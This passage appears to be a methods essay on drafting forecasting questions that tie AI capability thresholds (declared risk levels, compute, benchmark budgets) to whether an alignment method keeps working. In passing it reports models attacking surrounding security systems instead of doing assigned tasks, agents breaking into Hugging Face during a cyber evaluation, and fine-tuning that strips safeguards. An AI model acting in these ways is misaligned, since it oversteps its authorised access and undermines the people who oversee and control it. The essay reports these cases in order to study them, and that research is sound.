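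The change in the middle row matters most because a similar ability now counts at a lower level. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because it might help novices create biological threats. Under the older definition, much the same worry would have fallen under Critical. On a question about Critical, a resolver using the old text could therefore have had to consider a Yes in 2025, while one using the new text would have waited for a much stronger model.

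Even with a fixed definition, "if tested" makes the question impossible to resolve if nobody runs the test, because a clairvoyant who could see every future event would still see no result. The phrase is meant to make the condition depend on the model's real ability, so that a developer can't avoid it by not running the test.

The proposal describes a test in which an expert uses the model to develop a previously unknown threat that a panel judges to be about as harmful as the most dangerous class of biological agents. A second expert with similar skills would have to fail at the same task without the model. No responsible organisation would run this test, since a positive result would mean that somebody had created a weapon. Safer tests of laboratory knowledge exist, but passing them does not show that a model meets the definition.

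Covering three companies adds another problem, because OpenAI applies its threshold to its own models, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different thresholds for theirs. An Anthropic model could have the ability without any organisation comparing it with OpenAI's definition. The drafter could instead ask whether a developer declares the level, or whether a named panel, using published evidence, judges by a fixed date that a model has the ability. The panel question is closer to the original intent, but forecasters also have to predict how cautious the panel will be.

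This question's definition of breaking a commitment includes formally weakening one. The question could therefore also resolve Yes if a company lowers its requirements in a new version of its safety framework, even if nobody has violated the policy in force.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, which affects questions that name its older safety levels. A question can fix the old definition by specifying the policy version, and a resolver can then apply it to new models, but Anthropic may no longer publish assessments against it. The resolver could instead use the nearest new threshold, which will have assessments but may be easier or harder to meet.

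Basing the condition on the safeguards that accompanied an old level would not help much either, because they were vaguely worded. In early 2025, Anthropic's commitment for its ASL-3 safety level was to make theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers "unlikely", but it gave no probability. Google DeepMind's framework at that time described protections that "may" apply.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it would revise the framework again, but two weeks later it designated Astra using almost the same definition as in 2025. Anyone drafting a question with a 2029 deadline should expect the levels to change before then.

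The decision-makers may also change. The 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A condition that requires a finding by the Safety Advisory Group could therefore fail even if OpenAI still assesses its models in another way.

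### When the label and the outcome share a cause

A declared level depends on the developer as well as the model. A cautious developer tests more thoroughly and needs less evidence before it declares a level, and it probably also spends more on alignment. The developer's caution then affects both whether the condition is met and how the outcome question resolves.

Suppose half of all models with a dangerous capability come from cautious developers, who declare the capability for 80% of these models, and half come from other developers, who declare it for 20%. M works on 60% of the cautious developers' models and 20% of the others', whether or not the capability was declared. M then works on 52% of the declared models, 28% of the undeclared ones and 40% of all models with the capability. A reader who took 52% as M's chance of working on any model with the capability would overestimate it by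 12 percentage points.

A label can also affect alignment directly, because the developer responds to it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra attempted none.

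OpenAI had several reasons for this work. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the alignment research behind Astra had begun long before, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the possible Critical rating. In a correction dated 9 September, OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

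The developer's response to a label could also reduce the named misbehaviour below the minimum rate at which the outcome question can test M fairly.

Developers also have reason to avoid declaring a model Critical, because that status requires safeguards during development, which can delay the model while competitors continue. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September. A developer under more competitive pressure might demand stronger evidence before declaring Critical and also rush its alignment work.

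The main argument for declared levels is that developers have evidence that outsiders lack. They can test a model before release, at its highest settings and in a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. In Astra's case, a perfect score on ExploitBench could not show how far the model's ability went. The expert assessments were much more informative, but they required access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, which OpenAI initially limited to a small group of testers. A declaration is also public and dated, so two readers will usually agree on whether it meets a well-worded condition.

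This is a good case for using declared levels as evidence of capability, but it doesn't remove the shared cause. Whether that matters depends on the reader. A regulator who will act only on models that developers declare Critical wants a forecast for those models, including the effects of caution. A researcher who wants to know whether M survives a gain in capability also needs a separate measure of capability. Restricting the condition to one developer, as in the draft above, removes the differences between developers, though that developer's caution may still change before 2029.

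### Outside confirmation

A drafter can also require someone outside the company to confirm the level. Outside organisations already do some testing. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran biology tests on that system, and OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. But these organisations report the results of their own tests and are not responsible for certifying OpenAI's levels. The framework provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI considers it warranted and when it is available and feasible.

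Confirmation would help most with precautionary ratings. Suppose 30% of the models that a developer treats as High have the capability. An outside test flags 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. The share of flagged models with the capability is then

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

The condition would select models much more accurately, but it would miss a fifth of the capable models that the developer had rated High, plus any that nobody outside the company had tested. It would also leave the shared cause in place, because testers need the developer's permission and cautious developers are more likely to give it. Outside testing works better as a second route, so that a model counts if either the developer declares the level or a named evaluator with access concludes that the model meets the published definition.

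Common thresholds for the whole industry would reduce the dependence on each developer's own standard. OpenAI proposed this on 30 November 2026, with perplexity as a basis, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

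Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexities hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, whose natural logarithm is −300. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is e³, or about 20. If the other splits it into 150, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4, even though it predicts the passage no better. A threshold shared across developers would have to use a measure that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the average log probability per character.

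According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A condition based on them would at least have a number, but it would still depend on the developer.

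The proposal would also require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass a threshold. The first threshold focuses on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If developers followed this rule, every model past the first threshold would already have passed a review of its monitoring. The forecast probability that monitoring will work on such models would then be high partly because the rule had kept models that failed the review below the threshold.

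## Inference-time compute and other changes in what counts as a model

Most of the conditions discussed so far treat a model as having one level of ability. That has been a poor assumption since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, because a model's performance can depend heavily on its inference-time compute. The condition "a model scores at least 80%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how much computation the model may use on each task.

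### One model, two scores

An early example is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and again with 1,024:

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
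| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle at the price now listed | about $27 | $4,560 |

If a question had asked whether a model would reach 80%, it would have resolved No with 6 samples and Yes with 1,024. That condition is ambiguous because two careful people could reach different answers from the same results.

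A condition can also be meaningless, in that everyone agrees on the answer but it is no longer about the capability the drafter had in mind. Adding detail usually fixes an ambiguous condition, while a meaningless one needs a different threshold or measure. In the o3 case, "at least 80% at any budget" removes the ambiguity but may make the condition meaningless. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. With a large enough budget, its score would look like that of a model that understands the task.

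### Ord's argument against training-compute thresholds

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference-time compute undermines rules based on training compute. The argument has five steps:

1. A threshold on training compute is meant to separate the few models that could be dangerous from the many that could not.
2. It can do this only if ability depends mainly on training compute.
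3. Inference-time compute can substitute for training compute. In studies that Ord cites, using ten times as much inference often helped as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining.
4. Deployers and users spend this compute after training, so the threshold leaves it out.
5. A model below the threshold can therefore perform like one above it.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for the third step:

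log₁₀ E = log₁₀ T + 0.7 × log₁₀ R

T is the pretraining compute, R is the factor by which inference compute increases, and E is the pretraining compute that would give about the same performance without the extra inference. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, E is 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷.

The third step is the weakest, and Ord qualifies it. Many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. The gains are also largest on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. But Ord adds that developers were raising the plateaus quickly, and that o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

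*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives a simple account of one such plateau. Let a be the share of a test's tasks that the model can solve at least occasionally. If a checker accepts any correct answer, the expected share solved in k attempts is

S(k) = a × (1 − average of (1 − q)ᵏ)

where q is the chance of success in one attempt and the average covers the solvable tasks. As k grows, S(k) approaches a and never exceeds it. A model with a = 50% can't meet an 80% condition at any budget, whatever Ord's rule of thumb suggests. The rule is only useful well below the plateau.

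Even with this qualification, the argument is a serious problem for a condition such as "trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP" when the drafter uses compute to stand for ability. The condition stays clear, but it gradually stops indicating ability as smaller models reach the same performance through longer reasoning. It remains useful if the worry is that further training will overwrite method M, because ordinary inference doesn't change the weights.

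### Counting both kinds of compute

A drafter could set the threshold on E, so that both training and inference compute count. The result then depends heavily on the weight given to inference. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and given 1,000 times the usual inference, E is about 3 × 10²⁶ with a weight of 0.5, 1.3 × 10²⁷ with 0.7, and 10²⁸ with 1. All three weights fall within the range Ord cites, but only the two higher ones put the model above a threshold of 10²⁷. The drafter also has to define "the usual inference", which differs between products.

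Adding up the FLOP directly avoids the weight. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* uses such a total to work out how a developer should divide a fixed budget:

C = 6ND + 2NJΩ

The first term is the usual estimate of training compute from parameters (N) and training tokens (D). In the second, J is the number of tasks and Ω the number of tokens per task. This total is useful for planning costs but is a poor measure of ability. The model in the earlier example has 2 × 10¹² parameters and used 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining. Ten million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem would add only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one part in 20 million of the pretraining compute, while ten billion easy requests of 10,000 tokens each would add 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model could therefore cross a threshold on this total because it is popular, without any of its answers getting better.

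Ord suggests a two-tier rule instead. It would cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and any model above a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, whose later training lets it benefit from large amounts of inference compute. Ord concedes that this rule is more complicated and less clear-cut. Most leading models now reason at length, so most cases would probably depend on the lower threshold.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) looks for rules that apply when people use a model. The EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the emerging British regime all set their thresholds on training compute and don't cover inference. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But Ansari's ratings are for a company that cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a state that deploys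 a model itself. The ratings also don't cover models that people run on their own hardware.

A drafter therefore can't count on regulators to publish how much inference users buy. But evaluators publish the budgets of their own tests, and a condition can use those. Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen, and a forecasting question can do the same. The condition "trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and scores at least 60% within the evaluator's standard budget" excludes small models that succeed by using a lot of inference and large models that perform badly.

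### Did Astra solve three Erdős problems?

Publishing a budget doesn't rule out disagreement. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of which were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check the proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, #74 for $218 and #126 for $247. The other four models solved none.

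Astra produced a third solution during the same run, a disproof of conjecture #1. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for its tokens at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The disproof came within $300 by the harness's count, but its true cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it when they recalculated the costs afterwards. In additional attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra also proved #548 and #571. This brought the total to five conjectures, for more than $220,000 across all attempts.

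Suppose a condition said "GPT-6 Astra solves at least three FrontierMath Erdős problems":

| Rule | Solved | At least three? |
|---|---|---|
| Official run, $300 per problem at actual prices | 2 | No |
| Official run, $300 per problem as metered | 3 | Yes |
| Official run, $500 and 24 hours per problem at actual prices | 2 | No |
| Any attempt, if the successful one cost at most $300 | 2 | No |
| Any attempt at any cost | 5 | Yes |

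Under the third rule, the question resolves No because the disproof of #1 took 27 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that only the official run is a benchmark score, since the other attempts used different budgets and set-ups, and some problems were attempted more often than others. That restriction is right for comparing models, but the five solutions are more relevant if the alignment claim concerns what a determined laboratory could get out of Astra.

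The number of attempts matters as well as the cost. Astra solved #74 and #126 every time it finished an attempt, but it solved #1 in only two of four attempts, and #548 and #571 in one of three each. If these frequencies were the true chances, Astra would solve at least three problems 78% of the time with one attempt at each problem and a generous budget, and 95% of the time with two attempts at each. These percentages are only rough because the frequencies come from very few attempts.

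The same condition could later show little about a model's ability to do new mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. OpenAI solved many of them in an October release of more than 700 proofs. A model trained on those proofs might reproduce three from memory, and the answer would then be a clear Yes. To prevent this, Epoch AI leaves out problems solved before a model's training cutoff, and a condition can do the same.

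### Writing the budget

A drafter can limit money, tokens, time or attempts, and each limit has its own weakness.

Dollar cost is an easy measure to understand, but prices change. In December 2024, Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) that the 6-sample run on 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for the same run. The run used 111 million tokens, so the assumed price rose from about $60 to about $600 per million. ARC Prize later adopted a price of $80 for the semi-private results but left the public figure at about $600.

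At these three prices, the semi-private run that scored 75.7% would have cost about $2,000, $20,100 and $2,680. ARC Prize's leaderboard had a limit of $10,000, so the same result would have been within the limit at the first and third prices but not the second. The cost estimate for the high setting changed just as much. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports a revision from around $3,000 per task to nearly $30,000, and the figure is now $4,560.

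A condition can deal with repricing by using the developer's standard prices on the day of the test and ignoring later changes. But it can't stop a fixed sum from buying more as prices fall over time. If the price per token fell by a factor of three each year, $300 in January 2029 would buy about 12 times as many tokens as in October 2026. By Ord's rule, that is worth about 5.6 times as much training compute. This increase is a fault if the drafter wants to measure the capability of the weights, but if the worry is that many people will be able to afford a dangerous ability, the condition should reflect falling prices.

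Token limits don't change with prices. For another benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies a budget of one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. But larger models use more computation per token. A million tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters and 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one with 2 trillion. The condition should also specify that hidden reasoning tokens count toward the limit, because they may be most of a reasoning model's output.

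A time limit does little to limit compute when a model can work in parallel. The high setting of o3 used about 172 times as much compute as the low one but took only 11 times as long. Faster chips also allow more computation in the same time. A model can also run out of time for reasons unrelated to ability. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at high effort in April 2025, the model returned only 37 of 100 answers, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as failures gives a score of about 30%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the easier puzzles tended to come back first, so the 82% is inflated. ARC Prize kept both scores off its leaderboard. A condition needs a rule for unfinished tasks, such as requiring that at least 95% be completed and counting the rest as failures.

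A limit on attempts works only if the condition also states the length of each attempt and how the final answer is chosen. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* compares choosing with a perfect checker to choosing by majority vote, using two equally common kinds of task that each have one right and one wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on the first kind and 30% on the second. It scores 45% with one attempt and 98.6% with ten attempts and a perfect checker. With a majority vote over a very large number of attempts, its score approaches 50%, because voting makes it almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second. Lean can check proofs, but an office email agent usually has no checker.

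In practice, the best budget is often one that an evaluator already uses, because a carefully designed budget that nobody tests produces no result. For the running example, the condition could read:

> If, before 1 January 2029, a general-purpose model solves at least 20% of the FrontierMath Erdős problems that were unsolved at its training cutoff, in Epoch AI's first official run of that model, with one attempt per problem and at most $300 per attempt at the developer's standard prices on the day of the run, ...

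The outcome question then needs a matching budget. If a model reaches X only with $300 of reasoning per problem, and the test of M allows only a few cents per email, M is tested against a much weaker system than the one that met the condition. The drafter should give the model at least the same reasoning setting in both tests. A task too short to use the whole allowance may not exercise the capability at all.

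### A curve instead of one point

Models can also rank differently at different budgets. Suppose one model scores 60% at $1 per task and 70% at $100, while another scores 40% and 80%. Neither meets a 65% threshold at $1, but both meet it at $100. Only the second meets a 75% threshold at $100, even though it is the weaker model at $1. Costa recommends measuring how performance changes with tokens, attempts and tools, because scores at one fixed budget can understate what systems can do or change their ranking.

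A drafter who has a curve of score against budget can ask for the smallest budget at which a model reaches a given score. As a rough example, o3's score rose 11.8 percentage points between its two results while the tokens rose 170-fold, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase. If the curve between those results is straight on a logarithmic token scale, o3 would reach 80% at about 2.2 million tokens per puzzle. The condition "Reaches 80% with at most 1 million tokens per puzzle" would then resolve No for o3 and Yes for a later model that needs only 500,000.

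This form separates progress in the model from increased spending, because the answer changes only if the curve moves. It also lets a drafter ask about M at two points, such as the lowest and highest budgets that reach X. But it needs results at several budgets. ARC Prize's leaderboard plots scores against cost per task, as the chart in The Decoder shows, but many evaluators publish only one result per model. The condition should allow interpolation between published results but forbid extrapolation beyond them, because scores may plateau just past the last one.

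### Which system reached X?

The running example says "on that model", which assumes that one fixed set of weights met the condition. Several common arrangements break this assumption.

**Teams of agents.** The harness for FrontierMath Erdős lets a model delegate work to subagents, so several copies of Astra may have contributed to one proof. A limit of $300 per agent would allow 100 agents to spend $30,000 on a problem. To prevent this, the drafter could write, "Copies of one model working together count as one system, and the budget covers everything they use." If only the team reaches X, the test of M should use the team too. The drafter must then choose whether to measure misbehaviour per agent or per team, because the chance that at least one agent misbehaves rises with the number of agents, as it does with the number of steps in a long task.

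A team may also combine models from different developers. There may then be no one who can apply M to all of the models, so the simplest rule is to exclude such teams.

**Routers.** A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models, usually to save money. Suppose it sends 40% of a test's tasks to a strong model that solves 90% of them and the rest to a cheap model that solves 50%. The product scores 66% and meets a 60% condition. If the router then sends the email-agent test to the cheap model, the outcome question depends on a test of M on a model that would have missed the threshold. The clause should say, "One set of weights must produce every answer that counts towards the score, and the test of M must start from the same model." Outsiders may be unable to see which model answered, and Ansari lists deployers who lie about this as a threat to verification. The drafter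 can require the evaluator or developer to confirm in writing which model was used.

A developer can change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the December preview, with less inference-time compute available and additional tuning for chat. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 75.7% and 87.5%. The preview would therefore meet the condition "o3 scores at least 75%", but the released model at those effort levels would not. Question writers should name a dated version in the condition and add this sentence: "A model with changed weights is a new model, even under the same name, and must meet the threshold itself." They also need to specify whether a successor can replace a qualifying version that the developer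 withdraws.

Distillation can turn inference-time compute into a lasting ability. Ord's example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which repeatedly used search to find better moves and then trained its network to predict them without searching. After 40 days, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Language models might be able to learn from their own long reasoning in the same way, though Ord thinks it is unclear how far this would go.

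A distilled model that reaches X at a small budget has the ability itself and should count. The question can say, "A distilled model counts as a separate model and must reach the threshold without its teacher." Distillation can also bias the comparison in the outcome question. If the teacher was trained with M, the student may have picked up M's effects from the teacher's answers. The rate of misbehaviour "without M" would then be too low, making M seem less effective than it is. The student used for comparison should therefore come from a teacher that was also trained without M.

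**Versions with safeguards removed.** A model that refuses to write attack code may score close to zero on a cyber-security test even if it has the skill. Evaluators therefore sometimes test a version that seldom refuses, while customers get one with refusals and external filters. A question about ability should include the clause "The highest score of any version counts, including versions with reduced refusals or with filters switched off."

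The outcome question needs a different rule, because a filter can block a harmful action that the model still tried to take. The model with M and the comparison model should have the same filters, or none. M must stay in place, even though some people would call it a safeguard. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove protections inside a model but may leave the platform's outside controls intact. A question about whether M survives such tampering should specify how much fine-tuning the attacker may do. Otherwise, the question could resolve No after an enormous amount of retraining, which would reveal little about M.

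## Writing the resolution rules, with a worked question

Even if a condition names the model, the measure, the threshold and the budget, the resolver may be unable to resolve the question because sources disagree, change or shut down while it is open. The drafter has to write rules for these cases in advance. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, since people have already forecast on the old wording.

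### Sources, versions and successors

If two sources can report the same quantity, the question writer has to rank them. The organisation that made the measurement should usually come first. For training compute, the developer has the logs and should come first if it states what its figure includes. For a benchmark, whoever ran the test should come first. News reports shouldn't count at all. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, for example, many outlets compared scores from two different harnesses.

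The drafter also has to decide whether the question is about what a source publishes or about the fact behind it, a distinction Metaculus draws in its FAQ. By default, Metaculus administrators try to replace a source they judge defunct, obsolete or inadequate with a "functional equivalent". This is sensible for most questions but risky for a capability threshold, because the same percentage can be much harder to reach on the new test, as it was when SWE-bench Pro followed SWE-bench Verified. The drafter can override this default with one sentence in the criteria.

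*Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, argues for looser wording. "The best published estimate" may hold up better than "the number published by source X", because X may close or somebody may find a better method. But someone may then have to decide which estimate is best. This is a serious drawback for training compute, since even a "Confident" estimate from Epoch AI can be off by a factor of three.

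Tests and documents need a fixed version. The drafter can save a copy of each on the day the question opens, including the test's rules, the definition of any declared level and the training recipe for M. A saved test can't resolve the question if nobody runs it, so the question also needs a rule for successors. If a successor already exists, the drafter can name it. Otherwise, the question can accept a new test once the maintainer of the old one has named it as the replacement and published a known reference model's score on it, provided that score is well away from both 0% and 100%. That score then becomes the threshold. For example, if X means "slightly better than GPT-6 Astra" and Astra scores 35% on the successor, a new model has to score above 35%. This is crude because it relies on one model's score, but it avoids converting percentages between tests.

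Sources don't always publish a single number. These rules cover most cases:

- use the central estimate and ignore the interval around it;
- treat a lower bound as an estimate of that value;
- read a range with no central estimate at its lower end;
- never round.

If a question uses the lower end of a reported range and doesn't round scores, METR's "at least 16 hours" meets a 16-hour threshold, and a score of 97.6% misses a 98% threshold. Using the lower end means some conditions are met later, but it makes false triggers rarer.

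### When no result appears

If no source reports a model at level X, there may be no such model, nobody may have tested the model that reached level X, or the source may have closed. The resolution rules can count a missing result as No, void the question or refer it to a panel.

In 60 of 100 hypothetical futures, a model reaches X, and in the other 40 none does. The measurement works in 36 of the 60 and 34 of the 40, and fails in the remaining 30. Among the models that reach X, M works on 18 of the 36 that are measured but only 6 of the 24 that aren't, perhaps because developers keep badly behaved models away from evaluators.

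| Rule for a missing result | Chance of meeting the condition | Chance that M works if a model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as No | 36% | 50% |
| Void | 51% | 50% |
| An accurate panel decides | 60% | 40% |

Voiding the question removes only the 30 futures in which the measurement broke down, and 36 of the remaining 70 resolve Yes. Defaulting to No keeps all 100 futures and gives 36%, because the 24 in which a model reached X unmeasured count as No, along with the 40 in which no model reached X. A reader who takes the 36% as a forecast of AI progress will underestimate the chance that a model reaches X.

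The choice between No and void doesn't affect the alignment forecast here, because forecasters consider only measured models either way. Only the panel includes the 24 unmeasured models on which M mostly fails. If measurement tends to break down for the most worrying models, a drafter should put more effort into the panel than into that choice.

The annulled question about a government finding on 10²⁶ FLOP shows how annulment affects forecasts. Its last community forecast on Metaculus was 90%. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether the president would revoke or materially amend the underlying order before November 2028, and its last forecast was 89%. A forecaster who expected a revocation to annul the 10²⁶ question could give both forecasts, because futures in which the question was annulled wouldn't count. If the question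 had defaulted to No instead, anyone who expected an early revocation should have forecast a much lower probability. The risk of revocation was already visible on Metaculus, since the question about the order had opened nearly four weeks before the one about FLOP.

Relying on a rule that officials had made under the order would have been little safer, because the president told officials to review all policies and actions that rested on it (Federal Register, 2025). The public may also be unable to read a government source. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a later order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model could get that status with no public record, so the condition should require a public statement.

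A voiding rule can also make it impossible for a condition to resolve No. Under the rule "void if ARC Prize publishes no qualifying score", the condition can only resolve Yes or be voided, so a forecaster loses nothing by answering 99%. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear mechanism for resolving No. The condition should therefore resolve No if the source is still working and no model has qualified, and a fallback rule should apply if the source has stopped working.

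The outcome question should resolve as void if nobody tests M. Defaulting to No would treat an untested M as if it had failed. Forecasters can estimate the probability of the test in a companion question.

### Which date counts

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in October 2027 and releases it in December. An evaluator tests it in January 2028 and publishes the score in March. The model meets a deadline of 1 January 2028 if the deadline applies to the end of training or the release, but not if it applies to the test or the publication of the score.

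RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* shows how to specify which date counts. New controls count if they take effect between the start of 4 November 2025 and the end of 31 July 2026, US Eastern Time. A rule announced in July that takes effect in August would not count. For a capability condition, the model's release date is usually the best choice, because it is public and doesn't depend on how busy the evaluators are. The evaluation figures then need a separate, later deadline.

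The window for testing M should open on the crossing date, meaning the release date of the model that turns out to qualify. That way, results count even if researchers test M before anybody confirms that the model reached X. But most of the window may have passed before the confirmation. If a model comes out on 1 March 2027 and its compute estimate follows on 1 January 2028, a 12-month window leaves two months after the confirmation for an experiment that involves retraining a model. The window can instead end 12 months after the release or six months after the confirmation, whichever is later.

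Backdating the scores of forecasters is a different matter. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's rule against scoring forecasts made after a qualifying model's release stops people from collecting easy points, but it also distorts forecasts. Suppose a strong model has just appeared, with a 60% chance that the estimate will put it over the line. If it falls short, another model has a 30% chance of crossing before the deadline. The honest forecast is

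0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%

But today's forecast will be scored only if the new model doesn't qualify, so forecasting 30% gives the best expected score.

For reasons like this, Metaculus allows retroactive closure only when the outcome doesn't depend on the timing of the event, and it ignores clauses that require retroactive closure in other cases. For anyone who wants to use the forecast, easy points after a release seem the smaller problem. An alignment question can backdate the test window without changing the scoring.

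### All, any or two of three

A drafter who doesn't trust a single measure can combine several. Suppose half of the candidate models have the capability the drafter has in mind. Each of three measures passes 80% of the models that have it (the hit rate) and 20% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). If the errors are independent and a measure passes a model with probability p, the chance that at least two of three do so is

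3p²(1 − p) + p³

This gives 0.384 + 0.512 = 89.6% for models with the capability and 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4% for models without it. Requiring two of three measures therefore misses fewer capable models than using a single measure, and produces fewer false alarms. Requiring all three nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the capable models, while requiring only one passes almost half of the models without the capability.

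Errors are rarely independent. A developer that trains heavily on test-like tasks will raise several scores at once. Suppose that for half of the models, all three measures give the same reading, right or wrong, and that for the other half the errors are independent as before:

| Rule | Hits, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Hits, partly shared errors | False alarms, partly shared errors |
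|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% | 65.6% | 10.4% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 48.8% | 89.6% | 34.4% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 84.8% | 15.2% |

The advantage of two of three measures over one is half as large as it would be with independent errors, because the three measures act as one for half of the models. If the errors were always shared, there would be no advantage. Under the earlier assumption that M works on 30% of models with the capability and 80% of those without, the forecast is 40% with one measure, 35% with two of three and independent errors, and 38% with partly shared errors. The drafter wants the forecast for models that have the capability, which is 30%.

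It helps to choose measures that go wrong for different reasons. Training on the test can raise both a benchmark score and a combined index, but it doesn't raise an accurate FLOP count by much. Under a two-of-three rule, though, two tests that always agree will determine the result regardless of compute, so a drafter who is mainly worried about contaminated tests should make the compute threshold mandatory.

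Some figures may never be published, which is another reason to require two of three rather than all three. If each has a 70% chance of being published, independently of the others, all three will be available only 34% of the time, but at least two will be available 78% of the time.

### Panels and mechanical rules

Mechanical rules can't anticipate everything. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurant sales of cultured animal products. By late 2021 it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly sell" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

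*Systematizing Epistemics* compares the choice between detailed rules and principles to accounting, where American standards rely more on rules and international ones more on principles. Forecasters usually want predictable rules, while readers want an answer that fits the purpose of the question. In the comments, the essay's author suggested a useful compromise, in which intent decides between readings of ambiguous wording but does not override clear wording. One commenter objected that wording clear to some people is unclear to others, and said they trusted the prediction market Polymarket less after it appeared to change its criteria for a US election.

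Many items in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, ask for a "resolution council's" best estimate of a quantity, such as the FLOP used in the largest training run. This gets an answer where no official figure exists, but forecasters then have to predict the council's estimate as well as the true figure. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils only for questions that might rank in the top 1% for impact. Under its guidelines, only its administrators can resolve other questions, so a drafter there can't simply appoint a panel.

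The arithmetic for three measures also applies to three panel members. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all read the same system card, their errors will overlap and the gain will be smaller. A panel is most useful as a fallback for cases listed in advance, when it has a deadline, publishes its reasons and excludes anyone who has forecast on the question.

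### Can language models write and resolve the questions?

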